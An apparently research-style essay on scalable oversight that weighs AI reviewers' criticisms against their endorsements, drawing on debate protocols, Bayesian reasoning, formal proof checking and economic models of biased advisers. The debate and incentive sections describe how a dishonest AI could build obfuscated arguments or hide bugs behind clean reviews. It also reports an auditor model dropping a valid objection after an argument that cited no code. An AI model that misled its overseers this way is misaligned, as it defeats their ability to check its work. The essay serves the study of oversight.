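# Should overseers trust AI criticisms more than AI endorsements?

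## What an overseer learns from a criticism or an endorsement

In AI oversight, an overseer decides whether to accept something an AI system has produced, such as a program, a diagnosis or a summary of a long document. The overseer may be a person or a model that people already trust. Overseers often have a second AI review the work first. Its review may contain a criticism, which claims that the work has a flaw, or an endorsement, which claims that all or part of the work is sound. A review that finds no flaws is a weak endorsement. Much research on oversight relies on the idea that criticisms deserve more trust, because a reviewer can point to a flaw for the overseer to check, whereas an endorsement gives the overseer much less to check.

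In *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) had one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, review real code changes from GitHub and a second copy audit the reviews. The reviewer approved one change, but the auditor objected, and Qiu and Gill confirmed by hand that the objection concerned a real bug. The reviewer replied with a general argument about the file and cited no code. The auditor then dropped its objection, and the bug was left out of the joint review. An overseer who read only that review would have seen two reviewers agreeing that the change was fine. Reading the whole exchange would have revealed the criticism, but the overseer would still have had to decide whether to trust it over the same model's approval.

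Overseers use AI reviewers because there is too much work for them to read and some of it is too difficult for them to evaluate. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) focused on making effective use of limited human oversight, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) focused on supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

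The shortage of human reviewers is most obvious in software. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure that users of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finish tasks about 56% faster, and says organisations let AI check AI out of necessity. According to research summarised in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), many AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) get no review, and automated agents do much of the reviewing on the rest.

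More readers would not always help. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, asked clinicians to assess GPT-4's answers to 319 medical exam questions, most of which the model had got wrong. The clinicians could search the web and spent a median of 29 minutes on each question. Their own answers matched the official key only 51% to 59% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the key or differences between British and American practice, but that accuracy is still low for experts with so much time.

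*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) explains how AI critics might help overseers. When people cannot judge the work directly, they can train a model on a simpler task whose results they can judge, then use that model to help them. The paper's example is that verifying a bug is easier than finding one.

### Four meanings of trust

Trusting a criticism more than an endorsement can mean believing it more readily, giving it more weight, putting more effort into checking it, or acting on it without checking. An overseer can sensibly do some of these and not others.

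Belief and weight are the easiest to confuse. Suppose nine code changes in ten are sound and a reviewer approves every change it sees. Each approval is 90% likely to be right, so the overseer should believe it but give it no weight, since the reviewer would have approved the change whether or not it was sound. People are also inconsistent in how much weight they give advice. *Verification Without Distrust* (2026) cites experiments on numerical predictions in which people gave an algorithm's advice more weight than a human's, and others in which they abandoned an algorithm after seeing it fail, even though it still outperformed the human alternative.

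*Verification Without Distrust* disputes the assumption that checking is the opposite of trusting. An overseer may check a criticism because it looks promising, or because the check takes only a minute. For lawyers, the amount of checking is a matter of professional duty. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) quotes Opinion 512, an ethics opinion under which the right amount of independent verification depends on the AI tool and the task. Under that opinion, a lawyer may verify less where earlier testing gives a reasonable basis for relying on the results. Checking also has the advantage of being visible. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that records of people's conversations with chatbots show what users ask next but reveal little about their private beliefs.

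Human-factors researchers call acting on a report reliance, which is a behaviour, and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. The philosopher Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes a kind of trust that is close to reliance, in which a climber who trusts a rope stops thinking about whether it is reliable. An overseer who merges a change because the reviewer approved it treats the reviewer like that rope, as does one who rejects a change because the reviewer complained. If the reviewer is wrong, the first overseer lets a bug into the product and the second throws away good work. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out that counting how often people go along with an AI does not show whether they were right to, because they may have agreed with it already or may follow correct and incorrect suggestions alike.

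### Bare verdicts and witnesses

A reviewer can claim that code is flawed with or without supplying a witness, which is evidence that lets the overseer check the claim without trusting the reviewer. For example, a witness could be an input that crashes the program.

Saunders and colleagues trained models to do these two jobs separately. In one task, the model answered yes or no to whether an answer contained flaws, and in another it wrote a critique. In one of their examples, a model had to summarise the setting of a story and placed it in a medieval kingdom. The critique said the answer should mention that the setting is a video game, which anyone can check because the passage ends with the words "Minecraft Steve". The model had to produce a critique even when the answer was perfect, so the existence of a critique was no evidence that the answer was flawed. The reader could learn only from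 what the critique pointed to, or from a separate yes-or-no score.

Qiu and Gill used the same distinction to fix their reviewers. The auditing model could originally only agree or disagree. They replaced "disagree" with two options, an objection that cites contradicting code and a concern that cannot cite any. When the auditor raised a bare concern, the reviewing model could no longer settle it with a confident reply. It had to find code that confirmed the bug, and keep the flag, or code that refuted it, and drop the flag. The system's score for matching human reviewers' comments rose from 0.457 to 0.533, compared with 0.495 for a single reviewer. This is modest evidence, because Qiu and Gill tested the new rule on the same hundred changes that had shown them the problem, and because a valid comment that no human happened to make would lower a system's score.

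A verdict can also be right for bad reasons. Recchia and colleagues collected 648 arguments in which GPT-4 correctly judged whether a programming solution worked. Expert annotators found problems in 323 of them. An overseer who scored only the verdicts would have marked all 648 as successes. Recchia and colleagues complain that oversight researchers have mostly scored verdicts and focused much less on whether a judge who rejects flawed work has found the actual flaw.

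### The two errors and their confusing names

A reviewer that gives only verdicts can raise a false alarm by criticising something sound, or it can miss a flaw. Precision is the share of its reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that it reports. A reviewer can have high precision but low recall, or the reverse. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial code reviewer that found 8.1% of the known defects, though 78% of its comments were useful. Usefulness is a looser standard than precision because it also credits advice on style.

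The term "false positive" has opposite meanings in different sources. In *Re: Introduce Sashiko* (2026), a Linux kernel maintainer writing on the developers' mailing list wanted an AI patch reviewer's false positive rate to come down before taking its reviews by email. A positive there is a complaint, so a false positive is a false alarm. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, survey the programs and models that score answers during AI training, and for them a false positive is a reward for a wrong answer. That is a missed flaw, or a false assurance if the checker explicitly declares the answer sound. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) likewise counts accepting valid work as a true positive, while Chen and colleagues count rejection as the positive result, as the kernel maintainer does. The meaning of "precision" also changes. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers of mathematics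 have a precision of at least 0.99, which means that almost every answer the checkers accept is correct.

"False alarm rate" can mean either the share of sound work that the reviewer flags or the share of flags that are wrong. In the example below, these are 20% and 69% for the same reviewer.

### Bayes' rule and three invented reviewers

What the overseer wants to know is how likely the work is to be flawed, given the report. That depends on the reviewer's error rates and also on the base rate, the share of work that is flawed before anyone reviews it. Bayes' rule combines them, and it is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that the work is flawed divided by the probability that it is sound:

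odds of a flaw after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability of getting that report on flawed work divided by the probability of getting it on sound work. A ratio above one raises the odds of a flaw, a ratio below one lowers them, and a ratio of one leaves them unchanged.

If 100 of 1,000 code changes are flawed, and a reviewer flags 80% of the flawed changes and 20% of the sound ones, the result is 80 correct flags and 180 false alarms. The chance that a flagged change is flawed is then 80 in 260, or 31%. The reviewer approves the other 740 changes, of which 20 are flawed, so the chance that an approved change is flawed is 2.7%.

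This reviewer's criticisms and approvals are equally strong evidence, even though its approvals are right 97% of the time and its criticisms 31% of the time. It flags 80% of flawed work and 20% of sound work, so a criticism multiplies the odds of a flaw by four. It approves 80% of sound work and 20% of flawed work, so an approval divides those odds by four. The approvals are right more often because most of the work is sound, but an overseer who looks only at how often each is right may conclude that the criticisms are worthless. If 90% of the changes were flawed, the same reviewer with the same error rates would give criticisms that were right 97% of the time and approvals that were right 31% of the time.

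The same effect occurs in medical testing. In *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, Habibzadeh (2025) gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer that detects 72% of cases and correctly clears 93% of healthy men. A positive result raises the chance of cancer from 80% to about 98% for an 80-year-old in the example, but only from 0.5% to under 5% for a 25-year-old.

How much an overseer learns from a criticism relative to an endorsement changes when the reviewer's two error rates differ. The table adds a lenient reviewer, which rarely criticizes, and a harsh one, which often does. The base rate stays at 10%.

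| Reviewer | Flawed work flagged | Sound work flagged | Chance of a flaw after a flag | Chance of a flaw after approval | A flag multiplies the odds by | An approval divides the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 80% | 20% | 31% | 2.7% | 4 | 4 |
| Lenient | 40% | 2% | 69% | 6.4% | 20 | 1.6 |
| Harsh | 98% | 40% | 21% | 0.4% | 2.5 | 30 |

The lenient reviewer's criticisms deserve a great deal of weight and its praise hardly any. Most of the harsh reviewer's complaints are wrong, but work it approves is almost certainly fine. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) gives eye doctors a rough scale on which a factor above ten is large and often conclusive, and a factor between two and five is small. The lenient reviewer's criticisms and the harsh reviewer's approvals have factors above ten, but nothing from the balanced reviewer does.

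*From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) shows the same reversal with two hypothetical medical tests and a patient who has a 50% chance of having the condition. The first test catches 98% of cases and clears 80% of healthy people, so a positive result raises the patient's chance to 83% and a negative one lowers it to 2.4%. The second test catches 80% of cases and clears 98% of healthy people, so a positive result raises the chance to 98% and a negative one lowers it to 17%.

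An overseer needs to know both how often a reviewer flags sound work and how often it misses flaws to judge what its criticism or approval shows. A simpler rule would be to believe criticisms from a reviewer that rarely raises false alarms and approvals from one that rarely misses a flaw. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* warns that the medical version of this rule fails when the other error rate is high. For example, a reviewer that flags 98% of flawed work and 96% of sound work rarely misses a flaw, but its approval only halves the odds of one, because it approves 2% of flawed work and just 4% of sound work.

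A reviewer's place in the table need not reflect how well it can tell good work from bad. Chen and colleagues borrow two measures from signal detection theory. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer distinguishes flawed work from sound work. The criterion, written c, measures how reluctant the reviewer is to reject work, and is negative for one that rejects readily. If z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, then d′ is z(share of flawed work flagged) minus z(share of sound work flagged), and c is minus half the sum of those two z values. The balanced, lenient and harsh reviewers have a d′ of 1.7, 1.8 and 2.3, and a c of 0, 1.2 and −0.9. So the harsh reviewer is somewhat better than the others at telling flawed work from sound, but it differs from the lenient one mostly in its criterion. A reviewer's criterion can also shift for poor reasons. Chen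 and colleagues kept an assistant's recommendation and the evidence fixed, lengthened only its account of the checks it claimed to have made, and found that some AI overseers rejected more correct work.

Likelihood ratios are steadier than precision when the base rate changes, but they can still shift. Habibzadeh cites a review of 416 studies of medical tests, which found more false alarms among healthy people where the disease was more common. Parikh and colleagues note that tests detect severe disease more easily than early disease. Similarly, a code reviewer tested on glaring bugs may do worse on subtle ones. Parikh and colleagues also multiply the ratios from eye pressure, the look of the optic nerve and a scan to raise a patient's chance of glaucoma from 2.5% to 98.7%. An overseer can't always do the same with several reviewers, because the multiplication assumes that they err independently,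 and AI judges often don't. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models, voting together, were equivalent to about two independent votes.

How often a report is right is therefore a separate question from how much the overseer learns from it. Criticisms have no general advantage in either respect, because the base rate can make either kind of report right more often, and the error rates can make either kind stronger evidence.

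A flag is much stronger evidence when it comes with a witness that the overseer can check. Suppose the balanced reviewer attaches to each of its 260 flags an input that is supposed to break the program, and the overseer runs them all. All 80 real bugs show up, and 2 of the 180 false alarms also seem to, because of a mistake in the set-up. The chance of a flaw after a confirmed flag is then 80 in 82, or 98%, compared with 31% after a flag alone, even though the reviewer is no more accurate than before. For its approvals to gain as much, the reviewer would have to attach evidence that the overseer could check and that would almost never exist for flawed work.

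## Why a flaw can often be shown and soundness often cannot

Evidence of that kind is hard to supply for work that has to be right in many cases. One failing input refutes the claim "This program works on every input," but one success proves very little. A program that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 18 billion billion, and a computer testing a billion of them every second would need about 585 years to finish. A reviewer who finds a bad input can give it to the overseer, who can run it in a moment. A reviewer who believes the program is sound can usually offer only a list of tests that it passed, and a faulty program may pass those too.

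The argument depends on the logical form of the claim. "Every input works" is false if some input fails, and a reviewer can prove that some input fails by producing one. The proof holds whether or not the reviewer is honest or skilled.

### A wrong digit and an unsatisfied clause

Saunders and colleagues trained models on two artificial tasks that illustrate the argument on a small scale. In one, a model adds two six-digit numbers, and a critic must identify a wrong digit and correct it. In their example, the model gives 1,505,629 as the sum of 505,579 and 900,050, and the critique is that the sixth digit from the right should be 4. The overseer can confirm this by checking that nothing carries into the hundred-thousands column and that its digits, 5 and 9, add to 14. To approve a sum, the overseer would have to check all six columns.

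The other task is a logic problem called 3-SAT. The model is given a formula made up of clauses, each listing three conditions, and must set every variable to true or false so that each clause has at least one condition met. In the example, the model sets g to true and both f and a to false, and the critic points to the clause "not g, or f, or a", where all three conditions fail. The overseer can confirm this by looking up three values, however long the formula is, but would have to check every clause to approve the answer.

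Saunders and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which critiques are easier to evaluate than answers, so the examples illustrate the asymmetry but don't show how common it is. A critic also saves little effort in these examples, since an overseer could check six columns or a few dozen clauses without one. It saves more when the work is longer.

### The analogy with complexity classes

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a witness, which is evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, whether some assignment satisfies a formula is an NP question, because a satisfying assignment is a witness for "yes". A problem is in co-NP if every "no" has such a witness. Whether a fast program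 works on every input of a given length is a co-NP question, because an input on which it fails is a witness for "no".

Saunders and colleagues use these classes as an analogy for oversight, which they take from *AI safety via debate* by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018). The overseer is a polynomial-time algorithm, the AI has unlimited computing power, and the question is which problems the overseer can train the AI to solve. If people have to demonstrate the answers themselves, training reaches only P. If they only have to evaluate answers that the AI finds, it reaches NP and co-NP. A critic takes it one level higher, to problems of this form:

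there is an answer x such that, for every critique y, the judge still accepts x

The critic searches through the possible critiques and presents the best one, so the overseer has to judge only that one. If the critic finds nothing, the overseer's acceptance depends on how well the critic searched. In the analogy, the critic has unlimited computing power, so its failure to find a flaw proves that the answer is sound, but a real critic may have missed one. Irving and colleagues stress that these are only analogies and that they do not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in these complexity classes.

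### What makes a criticism valid

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, give a formal definition of a valid critique. They want to test models on mathematics that people can no longer grade from start to finish. A critique in their scheme is a claim c together with a witness w, such as a counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction between two lines. A verifier V with a limited budget B examines the witness and returns one of three results: upheld, rejected or unresolved. A critique of the answer a to a question q is valid if

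Check_V(w; q, a, B) = UPHELD

The verifier should need to read only a short excerpt of the answer to check a witness, and it must never uphold a bad one. If both conditions hold, a valid critique proves that the answer is wrong. If no critic produces one, that shows only that these critics did not convince this verifier within this budget. A critic can also win by showing that the answer omits steps the verifier would need, so an author cannot avoid criticism by writing obscurely.

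Marro and colleagues had eight models write 352 questions in 44 areas of mathematics and then try one another's questions, for 2,464 possible question-answer pairs. When a critic found fault with an answer, a panel of other models judged the complaint. The panel unanimously upheld 566 complaints, unanimously rejected 10, and passed the other 44 to people with postgraduate degrees. Marro and colleagues also used a stronger model as an answer key. The models' critiques agreed with it 88% to 96% of the time, even though the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%. They conclude that catching errors is much easier than avoiding them. That fits the asymmetry, although an agreement rate does not separate missed flaws from false alarms, and the answer key was also a model.

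Two surviving answers to the same question contradicted each other in 160 of 3,779 pairs (4.2%), so at least one answer in each of those pairs had to be wrong. The rate was 14% to 18% for pairs that included an answer from GPT-3.5, the weakest model, and at most 0.4% for pairs from the strongest models. The real number of missed flaws may be higher, because two answers that are wrong in the same way do not contradict each other.

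### How many checks it takes to accept

Marro and colleagues assume that the verifier never upholds a bad witness, but people make mistakes when checking. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, allow for such mistakes and put limits on both kinds of error. In their main example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser notices that one speaker, Lee, has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, and this overlap alone is enough to reject the schedule.

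To accept the schedule, the organiser first lists all J requirements that it must meet. In each round, the organiser picks one at random, asks the AI for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If there is a conflict anywhere, each pick has at least a 1 in J chance of finding it. A bad schedule therefore passes a correctly performed check with probability at most q = 1 − 1/J, whatever the AI replies. If the organiser performs a check correctly with probability at least c, the limit becomes

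q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The organiser starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by q̄ after every pass. A failed check ends the review with a rejection, and a score of 1/δ ends it with an acceptance, where δ is the risk of accepting a false claim that the organiser is willing to run. Zhang and colleagues prove two bounds:

chance of ever accepting a false claim ≤ δ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ a₁c₁ × a₂c₂ × … × a_K c_K

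Here a is the minimum chance that an honest AI answers adequately in a given round, and K is the number of rounds needed to reach the threshold. The first bound holds even if the AI adapts its answers to deceive. The second gets weaker with every round, because each check is another chance for a mistake to make a sound schedule fail.

Suppose there are 200 requirements, the organiser accepts a 5% risk and performs each check correctly 99.9% of the time, and the AI always answers adequately. The organiser must then pass the schedule on 599 randomly chosen checks before accepting it, and a sound schedule is guaranteed only a 55% chance of acceptance. Going through the whole list once would take 200 checks, so random sampling has no advantage here. If a critic points to Lee's two sessions, the organiser can reject the schedule after one check.

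Sampling works much better when a single error affects many possible checks. To check the product of two matrices, which are grids of numbers, a reviewer can multiply both the original pair and the claimed product by the same random column of zeros and ones, then compare the results. If even one entry is wrong, the results differ at least half the time. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, five such checks keep the risk of accepting a wrong product to 3.3%, compared with 6.2% for a person who multiplies the matrices directly and sometimes makes mistakes. The human error rates were assumed rather than measured. Still, the example shows that an endorsement can be easy to check when any flaw would show up in many of the possible checks.

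### Is it harder to lie than to refute a lie?

A flaw that is easy to check may still be hard to find. Irving and colleagues address this with a debate game. Two AIs give answers and take turns making statements, then a human judge decides which one said the most useful true things. Their central hypothesis is that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. They offer reasons to believe it but say only experiments can settle whether it holds in a particular setting.

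An example from Irving and colleagues shows how debate might expose an error in a claim too large for the judge to check directly. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two and gives counts for its parts, and Bob again picks a part with a wrong count. They repeat this until one number is left, and the judge only has to test whether that number is prime. For a range of 2^100 numbers, this takes about 100 steps. Irving and colleagues prove that, with the best possible play, such debates can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

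A criticism in this game can be as wrong as the answer it targets. In another example, Alice suggests a holiday in Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped at the objection would have rejected Bali for a bad reason. The objection is specific and sounds easy to check, but the judge needs Bob to point out the express service.

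### Errors that nobody can find

Bob's strategy in the prime-counting game requires him to know which half is wrong at every step, but a debater may not know this. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges in *Debate update* and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They call this an obfuscated argument.

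Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. An honest debater can show that it has smaller factors by running a standard test that doesn't reveal what they are. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without knowing something about the factors, which neither debater can find. The honest debater can say only that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

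The judge has trouble telling a long, sound argument from a long, flawed one. In both cases, one debater says the argument is very probably right, and the other insists that it contains an error but cannot point to it. If the judge checks steps at random, the sound argument always passes, but the flawed one almost always does too. Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might be able to tell the difference in the RSA example, because a mistake in the honest proof should be much easier to find than the factors of a huge number. They had no similar solution for the physics questions they studied. They believe that for all of those questions, a debater could build obfuscated arguments that look like honest ones.

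They describe how to construct such arguments. The debater picks a supporting claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that is probably true if the answer is right but only about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false claims to support almost anything. Since the debater doesn't know which claims are false, questioning won't expose them.

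Obfuscated arguments weaken the case for trusting only criticisms that come with witnesses. A critic can have good reason to say "this is wrong somewhere", and be right, without being able to point to the flaw. An overseer who ignores such criticisms will accept obfuscated arguments, but one who acts on them lets any dishonest critic discredit a long, sound argument. Barnes and Christiano conclude that overseers can rely on debate only if the argument is small enough for someone to find a single flaw or robust enough to survive a few. They believe many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

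### Criticism by probability

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest AI can win in a polynomial number of steps, even against an opponent that takes exponentially many. But the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For a code change, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

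*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a debate in which the critic can express doubt without locating the error. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into subclaims. The critic, a second AI called the estimator, assigns a probability to each. The prover then picks a subclaim, says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and splits that subclaim further. This repeats until a claim is small enough for a human to judge. If the prover named the right direction, it earns a reward in proportion to the estimator's error. If nobody can find the flaw, the estimator wins.

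Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither AI can identify it. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, in which case the estimator is off by only ten percentage points. If the prover hides the error among ten more subclaims in the next round, the estimator is off by at most one point, so the prover gains almost nothing by obfuscating.

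An honest prover can be sure of winning only if it can answer every subquestion its argument raises and the argument is stable. Stability means that if each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong, for some modest number ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, which gives a ρ of 4. In a chain of 100 steps that must all be right, ρ is 100, so a 1% doubt about each step can be enough to undermine the conclusion.

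The estimator does not need stability to protect against false arguments. It can win on average against a dishonest prover using a comparable amount of computation, as long as each split produces only a few subclaims. However, the protocol also rejects correct but delicate arguments, because it cannot tell them from incorrect ones. It is designed to accept more false alarms in exchange for fewer missed flaws.

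The result is also a theorem about ideal training, and real training may work less well. The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of rounds of splitting. With a ρ of 4 and five rounds, that is 1/4,096, a very weak training signal. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the way it defined stability. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error.

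### When the endorsement carries the witness

The asymmetry reverses when the claim is that something exists. "Some assignment satisfies this formula" is an endorsement that can be proved by showing one such assignment. A critic who denies it has to rule out every possible assignment. The nine variables in the example from Saunders and colleagues have 512 combinations, which a computer can try quickly. With 300 variables, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. Clever methods can avoid trying them all for many formulas, but no known method always produces a short proof when a formula has no solution.

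The same reversal happens in ordinary work. A reviewer who endorses a sentence in a summary can quote the line in the original that supports it, but if a critic objects that no such line exists, the overseer would have to read the whole document to confirm it. Saunders and colleagues trained their models to find supporting quotations as well as flaws.

An overseer can use this by asking for a witness from whichever side should be able to supply one. If a critic claims that a summary has no basis in the original, the overseer can ask the summary's author for a supporting quotation. If the author can't produce one, that is good evidence for the criticism, even though the critic had nothing to show. Similarly, a critic who disputes that a route is the shortest should be able to produce a shorter one, but if the dispute is only over whether a route exists, the defender should produce it.

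### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can turn a claim about infinitely many cases into a finite text that a computer can check. Lean, a program that mathematicians use for this, accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones under fixed rules. In late November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, as 张 (2026) reported in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*. The theorem, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, means that no efficient sequence of additions and multiplications can compute certain polynomials. Nobody could have confirmed that by trying sequences one at a time. An internal version of Anthropic's Claude found the proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean. At the time of the report, no mathematician had checked the whole proof by hand, but an overseer who trusts Lean can accept the proof without relying on Claude's judgment.

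Marro and colleagues doubt that formal proofs solve the overseer's problem, because if a proof is too long for people to read, they have to trust the AI that wrote it. This seems too pessimistic, because Lean can check a long proof regardless of who wrote it. The overseer still has to trust Lean and the match between the formal statement and what people meant.

Lean is fallible. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let a bogus proof of that theorem appear as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have since fixed it. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) advises readers to run some tests before relying on Lean code written by an AI. About 45% of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code, and nobody had yet run those tests on all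 of it. Three papers in OpenAI's collection, all without Lean code, have been retracted because of a sign error.

Lean also cannot check whether a theorem states what its author intended. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this specification risk and leave it to people to manage. For example, a formal statement might require only that a sorting program's output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that requirement, and Lean would accept a proof that it does. The overseer therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it, though not the proof. A critic can help here too, because the empty list is a short counterexample that shows the statement is wrong.

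In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified but considers this basically an appeal to authority, because he has not worked through them himself. This is still an improvement for an overseer, because many people can test one proof checker over many years, and the trust they build applies to every proof it accepts.

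### Flaws with no short witness

Most work has no formal statement to prove, and many of its flaws can't be shown with a short piece of evidence that an overseer can check. Omissions are a partial exception. A critic can point to a fact that a summary leaves out, and the overseer can confirm that the fact is in the original, but must still judge whether the summary needed it. If a plan ignores an important risk, there may be no original to compare it with. The critic can name the risk but still has to persuade the overseer that it is likely and serious enough to matter.

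Bad judgement is harder to demonstrate because people often recognise it without being able to explain it. Saunders and colleagues compare this to how people can tell cats from dogs at a glance but might struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat does not show a dog. Barnes and Christiano similarly argue that experts can be justifiably 90% confident of far more than they could prove to a layperson step by step.

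Recchia and colleagues describe how this could distort debate. A model asked for the most likely next word in a document may predict it correctly from patterns it cannot put into words. If another word is easier to defend, training by debate may reward the model for choosing that word instead. An overseer who counts only criticisms with witnesses runs a similar risk of favoring work that is easy to defend over work that is right.

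Weak conceptual arguments pose the opposite problem because they are easy to criticize. Anyone can say that an essay's conclusion doesn't follow or that a forecast rests on a doubtful assumption, and such complaints apply to good work almost as well as to bad. If a critic raises such a complaint against 90% of weak arguments and 80% of strong ones, its likelihood ratio is only 1.1, so it should barely change the overseer's mind. Yet evaluating the complaint may take longer than reading the essay, since the overseer often needs several rounds of questions to find out what the critic means. A vague complaint can also seem more convincing because readers fill in whatever weakness they already suspect.

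In some of these fields, the finished work is easier to judge than criticism of it. An overseer may find it hard to assess a theory of share trading as an argument, but can measure whether trades based on it make money. A record of such results can then be a better reason to trust someone than a record of finding fault.

Some conceptual criticisms can still come with checkable evidence. If a forecast depends on fitting one particular curve to past data, a critic can fit several others to the same data and show that their predictions differ greatly. The overseer can check this without settling which curve is right. If the critic says only that the forecaster chose a poor curve, the overseer has to weigh the critic's opinion against the forecaster's.

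## What an AI with reasons to mislead would say

When an overseer has only a reviewer's opinion to go on, the reviewer's incentives matter. The invented reviewers in the first section made mistakes at fixed rates, but a reviewer with an aim would give wrong answers when they served that aim. An AI can have an aim in this sense without having feelings or plans, if its training has rewarded reports that lead overseers towards a certain decision.

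Economists have studied this problem since the early 1980s, with salesmen, lobbyists and political advisers in the reviewer's place.

### Advice that nobody can check

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an adviser who knows something that a listener doesn't, where the two want somewhat different decisions. The adviser reports only which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the ranges get wider as the two sides' interests diverge.

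Suppose the quality of a piece of work is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. The overseer wants to rate it accurately, but the reviewer wants the rating to be 10 points too high. If the reviewer gave exact scores, it would add 10 to each, the overseer would learn to subtract 10, the reviewer would start adding 20, and the scores would soon be meaningless. But two vague verdicts can remain reliable. The reviewer calls work below 30 "poor" and work above 30 "good", and the overseer rates them 15 and 65, the midpoints of the two ranges. For work worth exactly 30, the reviewer would like a rating of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65. It prefers 15 for anything worse and 65 for anything better, so it has no reason to lie.

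If the reviewer wants b extra points, the cutoff between the verdicts is 50 − 2b. If b is 25 or more, there is no cutoff and the overseer learns nothing.

In this example, a criticism narrows the quality to a 30-point range, while praise narrows it only to a 70-point range. If the reviewer wanted ratings 10 points too low, the line would move to 70 and praise would be more informative. So when the overseer can't check anything, they learn more from the verdict that goes against the reviewer's bias.

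### Evidence that an adviser can hide but not fake

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but can't misreport them, perhaps because the buyer can ask for a demonstration. A sceptical buyer assumes that anything the salesman holds back is bad, so salesmen with the best products reveal everything. Buyers then know that a silent salesman's product is not among the best, so salesmen with the next best products have a reason to speak up too. The same reasoning applies at each lower level of quality, until every salesman discloses everything that matters to the buyer.

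An overseer can apply the same scepticism to endorsements. If a reviewer normally reports the results of six test suites and today reports five, the overseer should suspect that the sixth went badly. This works because the overseer knows the sixth suite exists. Milgrom's result requires that the buyer can detect concealment, which he says amounts to being able to verify the statement "I have reported everything I know."

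Overseers usually can't verify that a reviewer has reported every flaw it found. A reviewer that found nothing and a reviewer that hid a bug submit the same clean review. Suppose 10% of code changes are flawed, and the reviewer finds 80% of the flaws and never raises a false alarm. If it reports everything it finds, a clean review leaves a 2.2% chance of a flaw. If it hides everything, the chance stays at 10%. An overseer who thinks these two possibilities are equally likely should put the chance at about 6%. By contrast, an input that crashes the program proves there is a flaw, whatever the reviewer's motives.

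One remedy is to hear from more than one interested party. Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, find that competition between the parties may be unnecessary if the listener is sophisticated and knows both their motives and which facts matter. Without that knowledge, competition is not generally enough, but it can be when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed. An overseer facing thousands of lines of unfamiliar code often does not know which facts matter, and so needs a critic that gains when the AI that wrote the code loses. A second copy of the same model may not have that incentive.

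### Advice that goes against the adviser's bias

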